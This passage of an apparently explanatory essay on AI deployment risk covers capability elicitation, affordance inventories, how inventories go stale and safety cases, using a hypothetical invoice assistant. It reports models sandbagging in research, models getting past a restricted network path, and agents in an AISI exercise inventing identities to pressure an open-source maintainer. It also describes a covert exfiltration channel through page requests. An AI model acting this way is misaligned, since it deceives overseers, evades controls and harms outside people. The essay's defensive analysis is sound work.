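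Testers can argue directly or indirectly that a model is unable to do a task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes a direct argument as one in which the model fails despite having a proper incentive and a scenario close to the real deployment. An indirect argument shows that the model lacks a particular skill, such as strategic planning in the case of manipulating people, and relies on the further premise that the task can't be done without it. Both arguments assume that the model performed as well as it could, which an auditor does not need to assume about a firewall.

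Refuting an inability claim takes some judgement, because one success may be luck. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts out of five. That is a sensible rule for comparing models, but a risk assessor also has to consider how many attempts the deployment allows. If a model succeeds once in 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 300 is

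1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so a failure rate of 99% offers little comfort if nobody limits the retries.

Fewer parties hold the facts about a model's abilities than the facts about a deployment, but the facts about abilities are harder for an outsider to get. Developers sometimes switch off safety filters so that a trusted tester can see what a model can do. The invoice company can test its own container, but it probably would not get that kind of access to the model, so it has to take the model's abilities largely on trust.

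### Elicitation and the weakness of a failed attempt

Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's full ability, such as choosing the harness, writing the prompt, supplying tools and examples, and allowing enough computation. These choices can change the result more than switching models would.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports one model's results in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and the model's best score with it was 62.7%. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and the model reached 99.9% with it. At the "low" reasoning effort setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard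 harness and 98.0% with the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings are again retained reasoning and condensed conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved a level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings on. Anyone who had taken the leaderboard as evidence of inability would have been wrong about that game.

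The amount of computation a tester allows can matter as much as the harness. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more *tokens*, the units of text a model reads and writes, than most published tests do. On 12 hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely between models. On a software benchmark, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

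A tester can learn something from whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where *B* is the largest budget tested and *y* is the score at a given budget. The result is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a score that rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling gives *g* ≈ 10 points. The researchers call growth weak if *g* is below 1. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so none of the scores showed how far the model could go. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that it may come from the test's own restrictions, such as a time limit or poor handling of long conversations.

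Testers also put more effort into some models than others. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of how long a task models can complete, and did less tuning for the rest. METR therefore treats its measurements as lower bounds.

All of this assumes that the model is trying, but a model may *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes experiments on models that researchers had prompted or trained to hold back. Common prompting techniques sometimes lowered the models' scores further. Retraining a whole model on very few correct demonstrations gave results that varied widely between runs. The researchers' own method changes far fewer of the model's parameters, and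 on one model it recovered more ability with four demonstrations than full retraining did with sixteen. The researchers already knew that the models had the ability, but someone testing a new model with one technique could easily conclude from one unlucky run that the ability was absent.

How much a failure should change a tester's mind therefore depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *s* the chance that the test reveals it if so. If the test never gives a false success, the probability after a failure is

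*q*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*)

If *q* = 0.5 and the model fails a test with *s* = 0.6, there is still a 29% chance that it has the ability. With *s* = 0.95, the chance falls to 5%. Nobody knows *s* for a new model, but a tester can at least report what determines it: the harness, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the steps taken against sandbagging. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim without those details as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

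### Whether affordances are the plainer facts

Affordance inventories and capability assessments differ less in certainty than the difficulties with capability tests may suggest. *The Loss of Control Playbook* comes close to treating the first as plain facts and the second as guesses when it recommends affordances and permissions as a way to act now while "largely sidestepping" uncertainty about capabilities. Its advice is still reasonable for a policymaker who has to decide something this year.

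Positive claims about both permissions and capabilities can be easy to establish. "The assistant has a `send_mail` tool" is a plain fact, and anyone can confirm that "the model can write a Python program" by watching it write a few. Safety arguments mostly need negative claims, which are hard to establish in both cases. Showing that a model has no route out of its deployment means ruling out every possible route, and showing that it lacks an ability means accounting for every prompt, harness and budget that might bring the ability out.

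The formula for a failed capability test also applies to a search that finds no route. If a search would find an existing route 60% of the time, an auditor who starts from even odds and finds nothing should still put the chance that one exists at 29%. The invoice company's inventory would have looked clean if the platform team hadn't mentioned the relay, just as Anthropic's test environments looked sealed until someone checked.

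*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In its example, people discovered only after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. The model already had the knowledge, but nobody had tried asking for it that way, a mistake similar to leaving an entry out of an inventory.

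A deployer can make its own search for routes easier, for example by sending all the container's traffic through one gateway, whereas someone testing a model for a hidden ability can't reduce the number of ways to ask for it. I therefore expect a no-route claim to be stronger than most inability claims when the deployment was built to be checked, though it may well be weaker when the deployment is sprawling.

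### Three kinds of barrier

Many inventory entries also depend on an assumption about the model. The auditor can find this assumption by asking what kind of barrier each entry describes.

| Barrier | Example | Which models it stops | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing component | The assistant has no credential for the company's bank account | Any model, as long as it cannot obtain the component | The inventory and the graph of the model's reach |
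| Rule enforced by software | The mail service rejects any email that nobody has approved | Models without the skill to defeat the software | The settings, tests of the rule and capability evidence |
| Instruction to the model | The prompt tells the assistant not to open the payroll folder | Models that comply | Evidence about how the model behaves |

A component counts as missing only if it is absent from everything the model can reach, not only from its list of tools. If an old message in the finance mailbox contains the bank password, the assistant has a credential after all. When the component is out of reach, the company can install a more skilled model without weakening the barrier.

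A software rule holds only up to some level of skill, because software has flaws and a sufficiently skilled model may find one. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got past a restricted network path and reached the internet during internal tests. An inventory entry that reads "restricted by firewall" can therefore accurately describe a rule and still be poor evidence that the rule will hold against a particular model.

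An approval step relies on a person as well as a software rule, so whether it works also depends on how persuasive the model is. The mail service may correctly hold every message, but a model that can write a convincing cover note may get a clerk to release the wrong one. An instruction is no barrier if the model ignores it, even if the inventory quotes the prompt accurately.

Evidence of capability also depends on affordances, because every capability test gives the model some set of them. Sharkey and colleagues define absolute capabilities over any hypothetical set of affordances, but a tester can try only some of those sets. The harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gave it a form of memory, which an auditor would record as an affordance. ARC Prize also tested the model with a tool for running code, and advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the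 model and its tools.

A risk claim about one deployment depends on the combined performance, so testers should read the inventory first and give the model at least the tools, memory, working time and retries that the deployment gives it. Retries alone can make a large difference. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested it, by between 6 and 17 points on average.

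### Stating the capability level a claim assumes

A claim that relies on a software rule should specify the rule, the skill that would defeat it, and the evidence that the model lacks that skill. "Secure against current models" is too vague, because an auditor couldn't tell when a model had exceeded the level. The invoice company could add a condition like this to its claim about policy F-2:

> This claim assumes that the model cannot find and exploit an unknown flaw in the container, the harness or the mail service. The evidence for this assumption is a set of hacking tests in which this version of the model had a code tool, 50 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task.

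The condition should also state the result and whether scores were still rising when testing ended. If they were, the tests establish only a minimum level of skill, and the company should assume the model is more capable than its score, though it has no exact way to decide how much more.

Where the margin looks small, the company can remove a component instead of relying on a software rule. For example, it could move the container to a machine with no network connection to the mail service and have staff load the invoices by hand. This would be inconvenient, but the claim about that route would no longer depend on how well the model can attack the mail service.

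### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

An inventory can't predict what a model will do with its access, even with the right capability level attached. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an example from its own tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff had deliberately given agents internet access during a hacking exercise so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. The developers' misuse filters were also deliberately off.

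AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst of these was an attempt to get harmful code accepted by an open-source project, in which the agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

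No agent escaped the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. An inventory that listed "open internet access, all public sites" would have been correct before, during and after the incident. In the Anthropic case, by contrast, the description of the network was false.

The models behaved differently with the same access. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These counts are a poor basis for estimating how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But the counts show that nobody could have predicted the outcome from the access inventory, since even Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 runs.

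Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to assess a system's propensities separately from its capabilities and affordances. AISI's account suggests that many circumstances can affect what a model tends to do. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within its scope, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to complete the task. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real.

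AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It left that access unchanged as models improved and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions outside the exercise.

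## What the two kinds of evidence cost and how long they last

The AI Security Institute's record of its agents' internet access stayed accurate, but the institute's judgement that the access was an acceptable risk went out of date as models improved. Evidence about permissions and evidence about capabilities both need renewing, so a company that relies on them has to budget for repeat assessments.

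### What capability testing costs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks that cover programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They ran 21,730 *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task) for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. A company testing a single agent would pay much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of these benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees to model providers.

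The fees don't include labour. According to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for the job, and running one could take weeks until they spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines. They also paid for one agent's runs and then had to discard the results because of leaked data.

Evidence of inability costs more, because the tester has to give the model a generous budget and several attempts. The invoice company's condition about hacking skill assumed 50 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. On 71 exercises, the number that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, this allows up to

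71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens

The models that Kapoor and colleagues tested cost between $0.10 and $15 per million input tokens in September 2025. At those prices, the full allowance would cost between about $1,800 and $266,000. Many attempts would end early, which would lower the total, but output tokens would raise it because they cost more than input tokens (five times as much for the most expensive model).

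Running a study with human participants also means paying skilled people for their time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant used one of two models and had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program. Participants using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Claude Opus 4.6. With ten people per model, such a comparison would take 160 hours of work and cover only one task.

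Published costs are approximate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) analysed 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that inconsistent cost accounting can distort comparisons between agents. Such errors are easy to miss because, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out, a program that counts a model call twice still produces a plausible total.

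### What an inventory costs

A single automatic check of a configuration takes very little time. Zelkova, Amazon's policy checker, usually returns a result within a fraction of a second. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a new version of a tool's input schema gives an agent more authority than the version a user approved. The check took a median of 22 milliseconds per changed tool on a two-core machine, and 10.5 seconds in the worst case.

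Reading an agent's code takes longer but is still relatively cheap. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares code inspection with tests of a running agent. An inspector can examine many agents at low cost, find problems early in development, and avoid the risk of an agent doing harm during a test. But the inspector may miss behaviour that emerges only in complex settings, adjustments the agent makes in response to users, and dependence on outside data or networks. For example, reading the invoice assistant's code would not have revealed the relay on the container's host.

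Inventories take more time and effort when somebody else holds the facts. Ameur and colleagues studied only tool servers that they could install themselves and run with dummy credentials, which excluded servers that run on a supplier's computers or require a real account. An auditor who needs facts about an excluded server has to ask the supplier, which may take weeks and produce no answer, as Staufer and colleagues found with most of the companies in their survey.

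A company's own files may not help much either. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents and found that about 0.5% explicitly declared the agent's permissions. For the rest, an auditor would have to collect the permissions from identity systems, network settings and the people who manage them.

The auditor also has to repeat this work for every deployment, whereas everyone who uses a model can share the results of its capability tests. If the tests cost *C*, each inventory costs *I*, and *N* deployments use the model, the cost per deployment is

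*C* / *N* + *I*

Suppose the tests cost $200,000 and each inventory costs $2,000. If there is only one deployment, almost all the money goes on the tests. With 1,000 deployments, the tests cost $200 per deployment, and the inventories cost $2 million in total.

Sharing tests works only if they cover what each deployment gives the model. A company that adds a powerful tool or allows many more retries may need to pay for its own tests. Companies can also share some of the inventory work. If many agents run on one platform, as in Hsu and colleagues' proposal, an auditor can examine the platform's controls once and record only the tools and credentials that differ between agents.

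Reconstructing an inventory after an incident can take far more work than keeping one. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to look for runs that had reached real systems, while a connection test in each environment would have taken a few minutes. Some facts may be lost, such as a permission that an administrator granted and later removed without a log entry.

### Changes that make an inventory out of date

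Some changes make an inventory entry false, while others leave the entries accurate but undermine a claim that relies on them. For configuration 15 of the invoice assistant, these changes could include the following.

| Change | What it affects | Where the auditor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers connect a calendar service | The tool list and the routes out of the company | The harness's requests to the model |
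| A supplier edits a tool's description | The recorded definition, and how the model uses the tool | A hash of the definition |
| An administrator widens the service account's scope | The permission entry and every route that uses the account | An export from the identity system |
| IT stops requiring approval for known suppliers | The claim that every email needs approval | The mail service's settings |
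| The provider installs a new model version | The assumed level of hacking skill | The model's version identifier, if the provider updates it |

The model uses tool descriptions to choose which tool to call. A misleading edit to a description could therefore lead the model to use a permission it had not used before, even though the edit grants no new permission.

A new model version can be hard to detect. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice at the same service address. Resellers of model access may also serve a compressed version under the original name. A company that runs the model on its own machines can avoid this uncertainty by hashing the model's files.

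Small updates can also matter. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a tool server whose `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit in version 0.1.34. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so a compatibility check would have found no problem. But a security rule written for one shell may not restrict the same command in another.

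### How often tools and settings change

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days. The median daily rate of change was 1.47% of entries. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, compared with the roughly 36% expected from compounding the daily rate, because a few entries changed repeatedly. About three-quarters never changed, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. New servers changed more often than established ones.

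These figures cover the public registry entries, and a developer can change a server's tools without editing its entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tools themselves in 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The study also tested a separate set of remote servers every week for 12 weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

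Only some changes matter to a safety claim. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 server packages and found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas. At least 76 of these, or about one in 16, added or widened an input that can determine what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. The sample was not random, and two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that an automatic search flagged as important. The share may therefore differ for another company's tools.

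Studies give mixed results on how often developers change the instruction files they write for coding agents. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 files for three products. Developers had edited between 59% and 67% of the files after creating them, depending on the product, and the median gap between edits was about one to three days. But *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 such files had never changed. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 58% of the files had no recorded edits after their creation. This may be partly because about two-thirds of those files were less than six months old.

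A file that never changes may be out of date. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that 24 of about 100 sampled files had never been edited, although developers had made other changes to all 24 projects since creating the file. Because these files mainly contain instructions, their edit histories are weak evidence about how often permissions change. The invoice company would learn more by counting changes in its own identity system and network settings.

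### Calculating the time to the first change

Suppose the invoice assistant's inventory has 40 entries and each changes once in 200 days on average. If the entries change independently and at a constant rate, the chance that none has changed after *t* days is

*P*(no change) = e^(−*nrt*)

where *n* is the number of entries and *r* is the daily rate for each. Here *n* = 40 and *r* = 1/200, so the inventory as a whole changes 0.2 times a day on average. Setting the probability to one half gives the median time to the first change:

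*t* = ln 2 / (*nr*) = 0.693 / 0.2 ≈ 3.5 days

The inventory therefore has a 50% chance of containing an outdated entry within four days, even though each entry stays current for more than six months on average.

Most of these changes would not affect policy F-2. If one change in 20 matters to the claim, such changes occur at a rate of 0.01 a day and the median rises to about 69 days. With the one-in-16 share from Ameur and colleagues' sample, the median would be about 55 days.

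Some inventories would change sooner. For 40 entries picked at random from the registry that Bharti studied, the median time to the first change would be about 1.2 days, and the chance of at least one change within 30 days would be about 99%.

Entries often change together, which the formula does not account for. In Ameur and colleagues' study, the developers of one server added inputs for file locations to 37 tools. If the invoice company's 40 entries formed eight groups of five that always changed together, the median time to the first change would be about 17 days instead of 3.5, but that change would make five entries outdated at once.

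### How capability evidence ages

Capability evidence can go out of date without any change to the deployment. A model's success remains good evidence about that exact model, because later research cannot undo a demonstrated ability, but a failure becomes weaker evidence as people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. For example, changing two harness settings revealed abilities in GPT-5.6 Sol that did not show up in earlier ARC-AGI-3 results.

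The testing software changes too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* notes that developers release new versions of harnesses, simulators and scoring programs within weeks, so one leaderboard may contain results from many versions. A correction to one benchmark's scoring moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. After the researchers reported three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, its maintainers reproduced them and added notices within five weeks. A capability record therefore needs to include both the test version and the model version.

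An update to a tool could make an inventory entry false and an earlier score a poor guide to how the agent performs now. When Liu and colleagues tested models on modified versions of tool servers, task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Test results for a fixed model no longer describe the deployment once the company replaces that model. How much the company should worry depends on how fast new models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress at METR by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. After *m* months, they would have grown by a factor of

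2^(*m* / 3.6)

or about 3.2 after six months and 10 after a year.

A company could use this trend to estimate when to reconsider a safeguard. Suppose it judges a sandbox adequate for models with up to four times the time horizon of the one it tested. If it keeps installing the newest models, it will reach that limit after two doublings, or about seven months. This estimate is rough, because skill at attacking a sandbox may improve faster or slower than skill at METR's tasks.

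*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate. The company can therefore be more confident about how fast its margin is shrinking than about how large it was at first.

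Scores on particular tests can rise even faster. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The March scores are still accurate for the models tested then, but a company that had treated them as a limit on future models would have been badly wrong within eight months.

A company can avoid this problem by continuing to use the same model, at least until the provider withdraws it. It still has to follow new research and test results to learn of better elicitation methods, because checking its own settings would not reveal them.

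### Keeping the evidence up to date

The company can maintain both kinds of evidence with a procedure like this:

1. Pin the versions of the model, harness, tools and container, so that updates wait for a review.
2. Export the running settings after every planned change and on a fixed schedule, and compare them automatically with the inventory.
3. Send any difference that could affect a claim to a person, and suspend the changed tool until that person has reviewed it.
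4. Review the capability evidence when the model changes, when researchers publish a better elicitation method, or when someone discovers a relevant software flaw.
5. Give every claim an expiry date, even if nobody has found a change.

A company can pin the version of software it installs itself, but usually not of a service that runs on a supplier's computers. A company that pins versions also needs a fast way to review security fixes, because a delay could leave a known flaw open.

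Returning to an older version can be risky too. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub tool that creates code repositories. If the request doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.4 creates a private one, but version 1.3 creates a public one. A company that went back to version 1.3 could therefore publish code by sending a request that was safe under version 1.4.

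**Finding changes.** *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes scanning agents' configuration files whenever someone commits a change and on a regular schedule. Each scan records the model and its version, the tools, a hash of the system prompt, and the other systems the agent depends on. If the agent depends on an unregistered system, a person has to review it. The scheduled scans are useful because they don't need an event to trigger them, but scanning only the configuration files would miss a setting that someone changed directly in production.

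Rechecking only the entries that have changed most often saves time but misses many changes. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most previous changes caught only 26% to 29% of the existing servers that changed later, and it could not detect new servers. Bharti recommends comparing hashes to detect changes to known descriptions and periodically checking every entry.

The comparison also needs current data. When Bharti checked 18,543 safety verdicts from his own scanner, 747 applied to outdated descriptions. About half of those were outdated from the start because the scanner was reading old copies of the registry. An inventory should therefore record when each system produced its export, as well as when the auditor read it.

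Companies can't rely on agent products to ask for approval again after a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products, including clients, development kits and a scanner. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked again when a tool's input schema became wider. The code editor VS Code, for example, attaches an approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid when the schema changes.

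**Deciding which changes need review.** A company that asks for approval after every change may overwhelm its reviewers. Ameur and colleagues counted how many approvals different rules would have required for existing tools in their sample.

| When the rule asks for approval | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to its input schema | 1,197 |
| An old request might no longer work | 617 |
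| The new schema might give the agent more authority | 645 |

The compatibility rule needs the fewest approvals, but it accepts 412 changes that widen what an agent can ask a tool to do, without flagging them. The authority rule catches all 412 with only 28 more approvals. By default, it treats every input as potentially important, so a developer can't avoid review by giving an input a harmless-sounding name.

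Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 approvals over 21 months could lead people to approve by reflex. The rule also misses changes in a tool's behaviour that don't alter its schema. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* shows that two releases can treat the same request differently even when their published definitions match. So the company still needs to rerun its tests of the most important entries, such as sending an unapproved message to the mail service.

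**Choosing an expiry date.** The 69-day median is a poor expiry date for the F-2 claim, because by then there is an even chance that an important entry has changed. To keep that chance below 10%, the company would have to renew the inventory after

−ln(0.9) / 0.01 ≈ 10.5 days

If automatic comparison promptly catches nine out of ten important changes, the rate of unnoticed changes falls to 0.001 a day and the company can wait about 105 days. This calculation covers only the inventory, so if the capability evidence is due for review sooner, the claim should expire on that date.

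### Safety cases that change with the system

In a *safety case*, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers often write one before deployment, but a later change can undermine part of the argument without anyone noticing. A *dynamic safety case* links each claim to the evidence it needs, so that a change in the evidence triggers a review of the claim.

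Several proposals provide parts of such a system. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a machine-readable record of an agent's tools, permissions, memory, autonomy and approval rules. Software compares each new version of the record with the previous one before deployment. The researchers made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, to the records of 13 open-source agents. The software correctly identified the type of every change. Because the researchers edited the records directly, the test didn't show whether the software would detect a change that nobody had recorded.

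Bharti's scanner now compares hashes whenever someone looks up a verdict, and labels the verdict stale if the description has changed. A negative verdict remains negative until someone repeats the assessment, so a developer can't remove a warning just by editing the text. A company could treat a safety case the same way, marking a claim unsupported when its evidence changes and keeping any known problem open until someone has checked the repair.

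The EU code requires the model provider to update the Model Report after a change in affordances, so a company that adds a tool to its own agent would still need to keep its own argument up to date.

Suppose an update to the invoice assistant's mail service adds an operation for scheduling messages. The automatic comparison detects the new operation and marks as unsupported the claim that every email needs approval. The company blocks scheduled messages while the auditor adds the operation to the graph and tests whether the mail service checks these messages for approval. If a scheduled message can be sent without approval, the auditor records a new route that contradicts F-2. Otherwise, the company can restore the claim with the new test result and a new expiry date.

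## Building the risk argument

The invoice company now has an inventory, a graph, test results and a plan for keeping them current. Whoever decides whether the assistant may run needs to know whether these justify the claim that it meets policy F-2. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects them to that claim.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from industries where an accident can kill people. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to check whether a product followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not make developers assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the developer must argue that the system is safe enough, and the reader assumes it is unsafe until the argument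 shows otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define "safe enough", the *arguments* give the reasons the system meets them, the *evidence* supports the arguments, and the *scope* sets the conditions under which the case holds. An affordance inventory belongs in the scope, as a description of the deployment, and in the evidence, as support for any argument that a route is closed. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a scope covers a model's design, training, safeguards and users, but a scope for an agent also needs to cover its tools, credentials and network connections.

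*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, is the other founding work on AI safety cases, and it sorts the arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures prevent it from causing one, that it behaves well although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The invoice company's argument is a control argument because it relies on the measures around the model, although the harm at stake is much smaller than a catastrophe.

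Researchers have since turned these outlines into templates. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and helped produce a sketch of a control argument and a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, and Barrett (2026) describes an external review of a safety case for a frontier AI system.

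### Three systems-safety methods applied to a coding agent

A safety case that considers only the model can miss hazards in the organisation around it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such hazards around a coding agent working inside the laboratory that built it. They modelled a generic laboratory, reconstructed from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. Its safeguards include sandboxes for at least some agents, human approval for commands outside an allowlist, monitoring, and human review before new code joins the shared codebase.

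They used three methods from other safety-critical industries:

- *System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) starts from a description of how people intend to run a system. The analyst lists who controls what and what feedback they receive, and then looks for gaps.
- *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) examines each control action, such as an order to stop the agent. The analyst works out what would happen if someone omitted the action, took it wrongly or took it too late, and what could cause this.
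- The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) treats everyday work as a set of linked activities. The analyst looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several of them could add up to a hazard although nothing has failed.

With STECA, the researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published arrangements. The public documents describe the laboratory's controls in some detail but don't identify who writes the rules behind several of them. They name an official who can authorise a temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can narrow a deployment. The STPA results include a case in which the order to stop the agent comes after the harm, because of a slow decision or a delayed warning. With FRAM, the researchers described how permission exceptions can accumulate while monitoring rules go out of date and reviewers receive more code than they can read.

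Carlucci and colleagues got further with public information than they had expected. They could build a plausible model of the laboratory, but they couldn't establish who is responsible for some of the rules or how well the controls work in practice. Several of the missing facts concern affordances.

| Missing from the public record | Is it an affordance fact? |
|---|---|
| Who owns the policy on what the deployed model may access, including later expansions | Yes |
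| Who writes the command allowlist and the sandbox's rules | Yes |
| The number and age of permission and sandbox exceptions | Yes; each exception is itself a permission |
| Who may pause or restrict a deployed model | Partly; it bears on the autonomy level |
| Who assesses catastrophic risk and reports incidents | No |
| How good code review is, and how quickly people act on alerts | No; these facts describe how well oversight works |

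A laboratory may have an owner for each of these rules without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They recommend that laboratories publish summary figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because a list of sandbox exceptions would also help an attacker.

### The last repairs to the invoice assistant

Configuration 15 of the invoice assistant closed the two routes that needed no approval, but both repairs are incomplete. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' failure scenarios, an administrator reduces a program's permissions, but a cached token issued before the change keeps working. The container's original token could send mail, and a copy may survive on the container's disk or in the assistant's notes file. The company therefore revokes that token and gives the harness a new one that the container cannot read.

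The company also removes the supplier portal from the page tool's list of fixed addresses, because the portal accepts uploads. The other two domains only publish pages, but even a request for a fixed page can carry information. If eight addresses remain, the choice of one conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Fifty requests convey 150 bits, more than enough for a bank account number. Only someone who could see the requests and knew the code could read the message, but the deployment still permits this route. To close it, the company has the harness download all eight pages every night, and the assistant reads the copies instead of requesting the pages.

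The result is configuration 16. The auditor reruns the graph calculation and finds that finance data can still go to the model developer, an approved recipient under F-2. The only other route out is `send_mail`, and the mail service holds each message until an employee approves it.

### The argument written out

The top claim is that configuration 16 meets F-2 from 7 to 26 December 2026. In short, finance data has no permitted route out of the company without an employee's approval, except to the model developer. The claim rests on five sub-claims.

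| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | Exports from the identity system, network and hosting platform; a full request from the harness to the model; gateway logs | A tool, credential or connection that is not in the inventory |
| The graph is correct | Manuals for every connected service; a second graph that another person drew independently | A permitted step that is not in the graph |
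| The rules are enforced | Probes from the container; unapproved messages, both immediate and scheduled, sent straight to the mail service | A connection or message that gets through |
| Approval works | The mail service's approval records; a trial in which staff receive faulty drafts among real ones | Staff approve too many of the faulty drafts |
| Nothing has changed | Daily comparison of the running settings with the inventory; version identifiers; a named owner for every rule | A relevant change that nobody has reviewed |

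Two of the sub-claims depend on what the model can do. Enforcement holds only if the model lacks the skill to hack the software, and the evidence for this is the hacking tests the company already attached to its claim.

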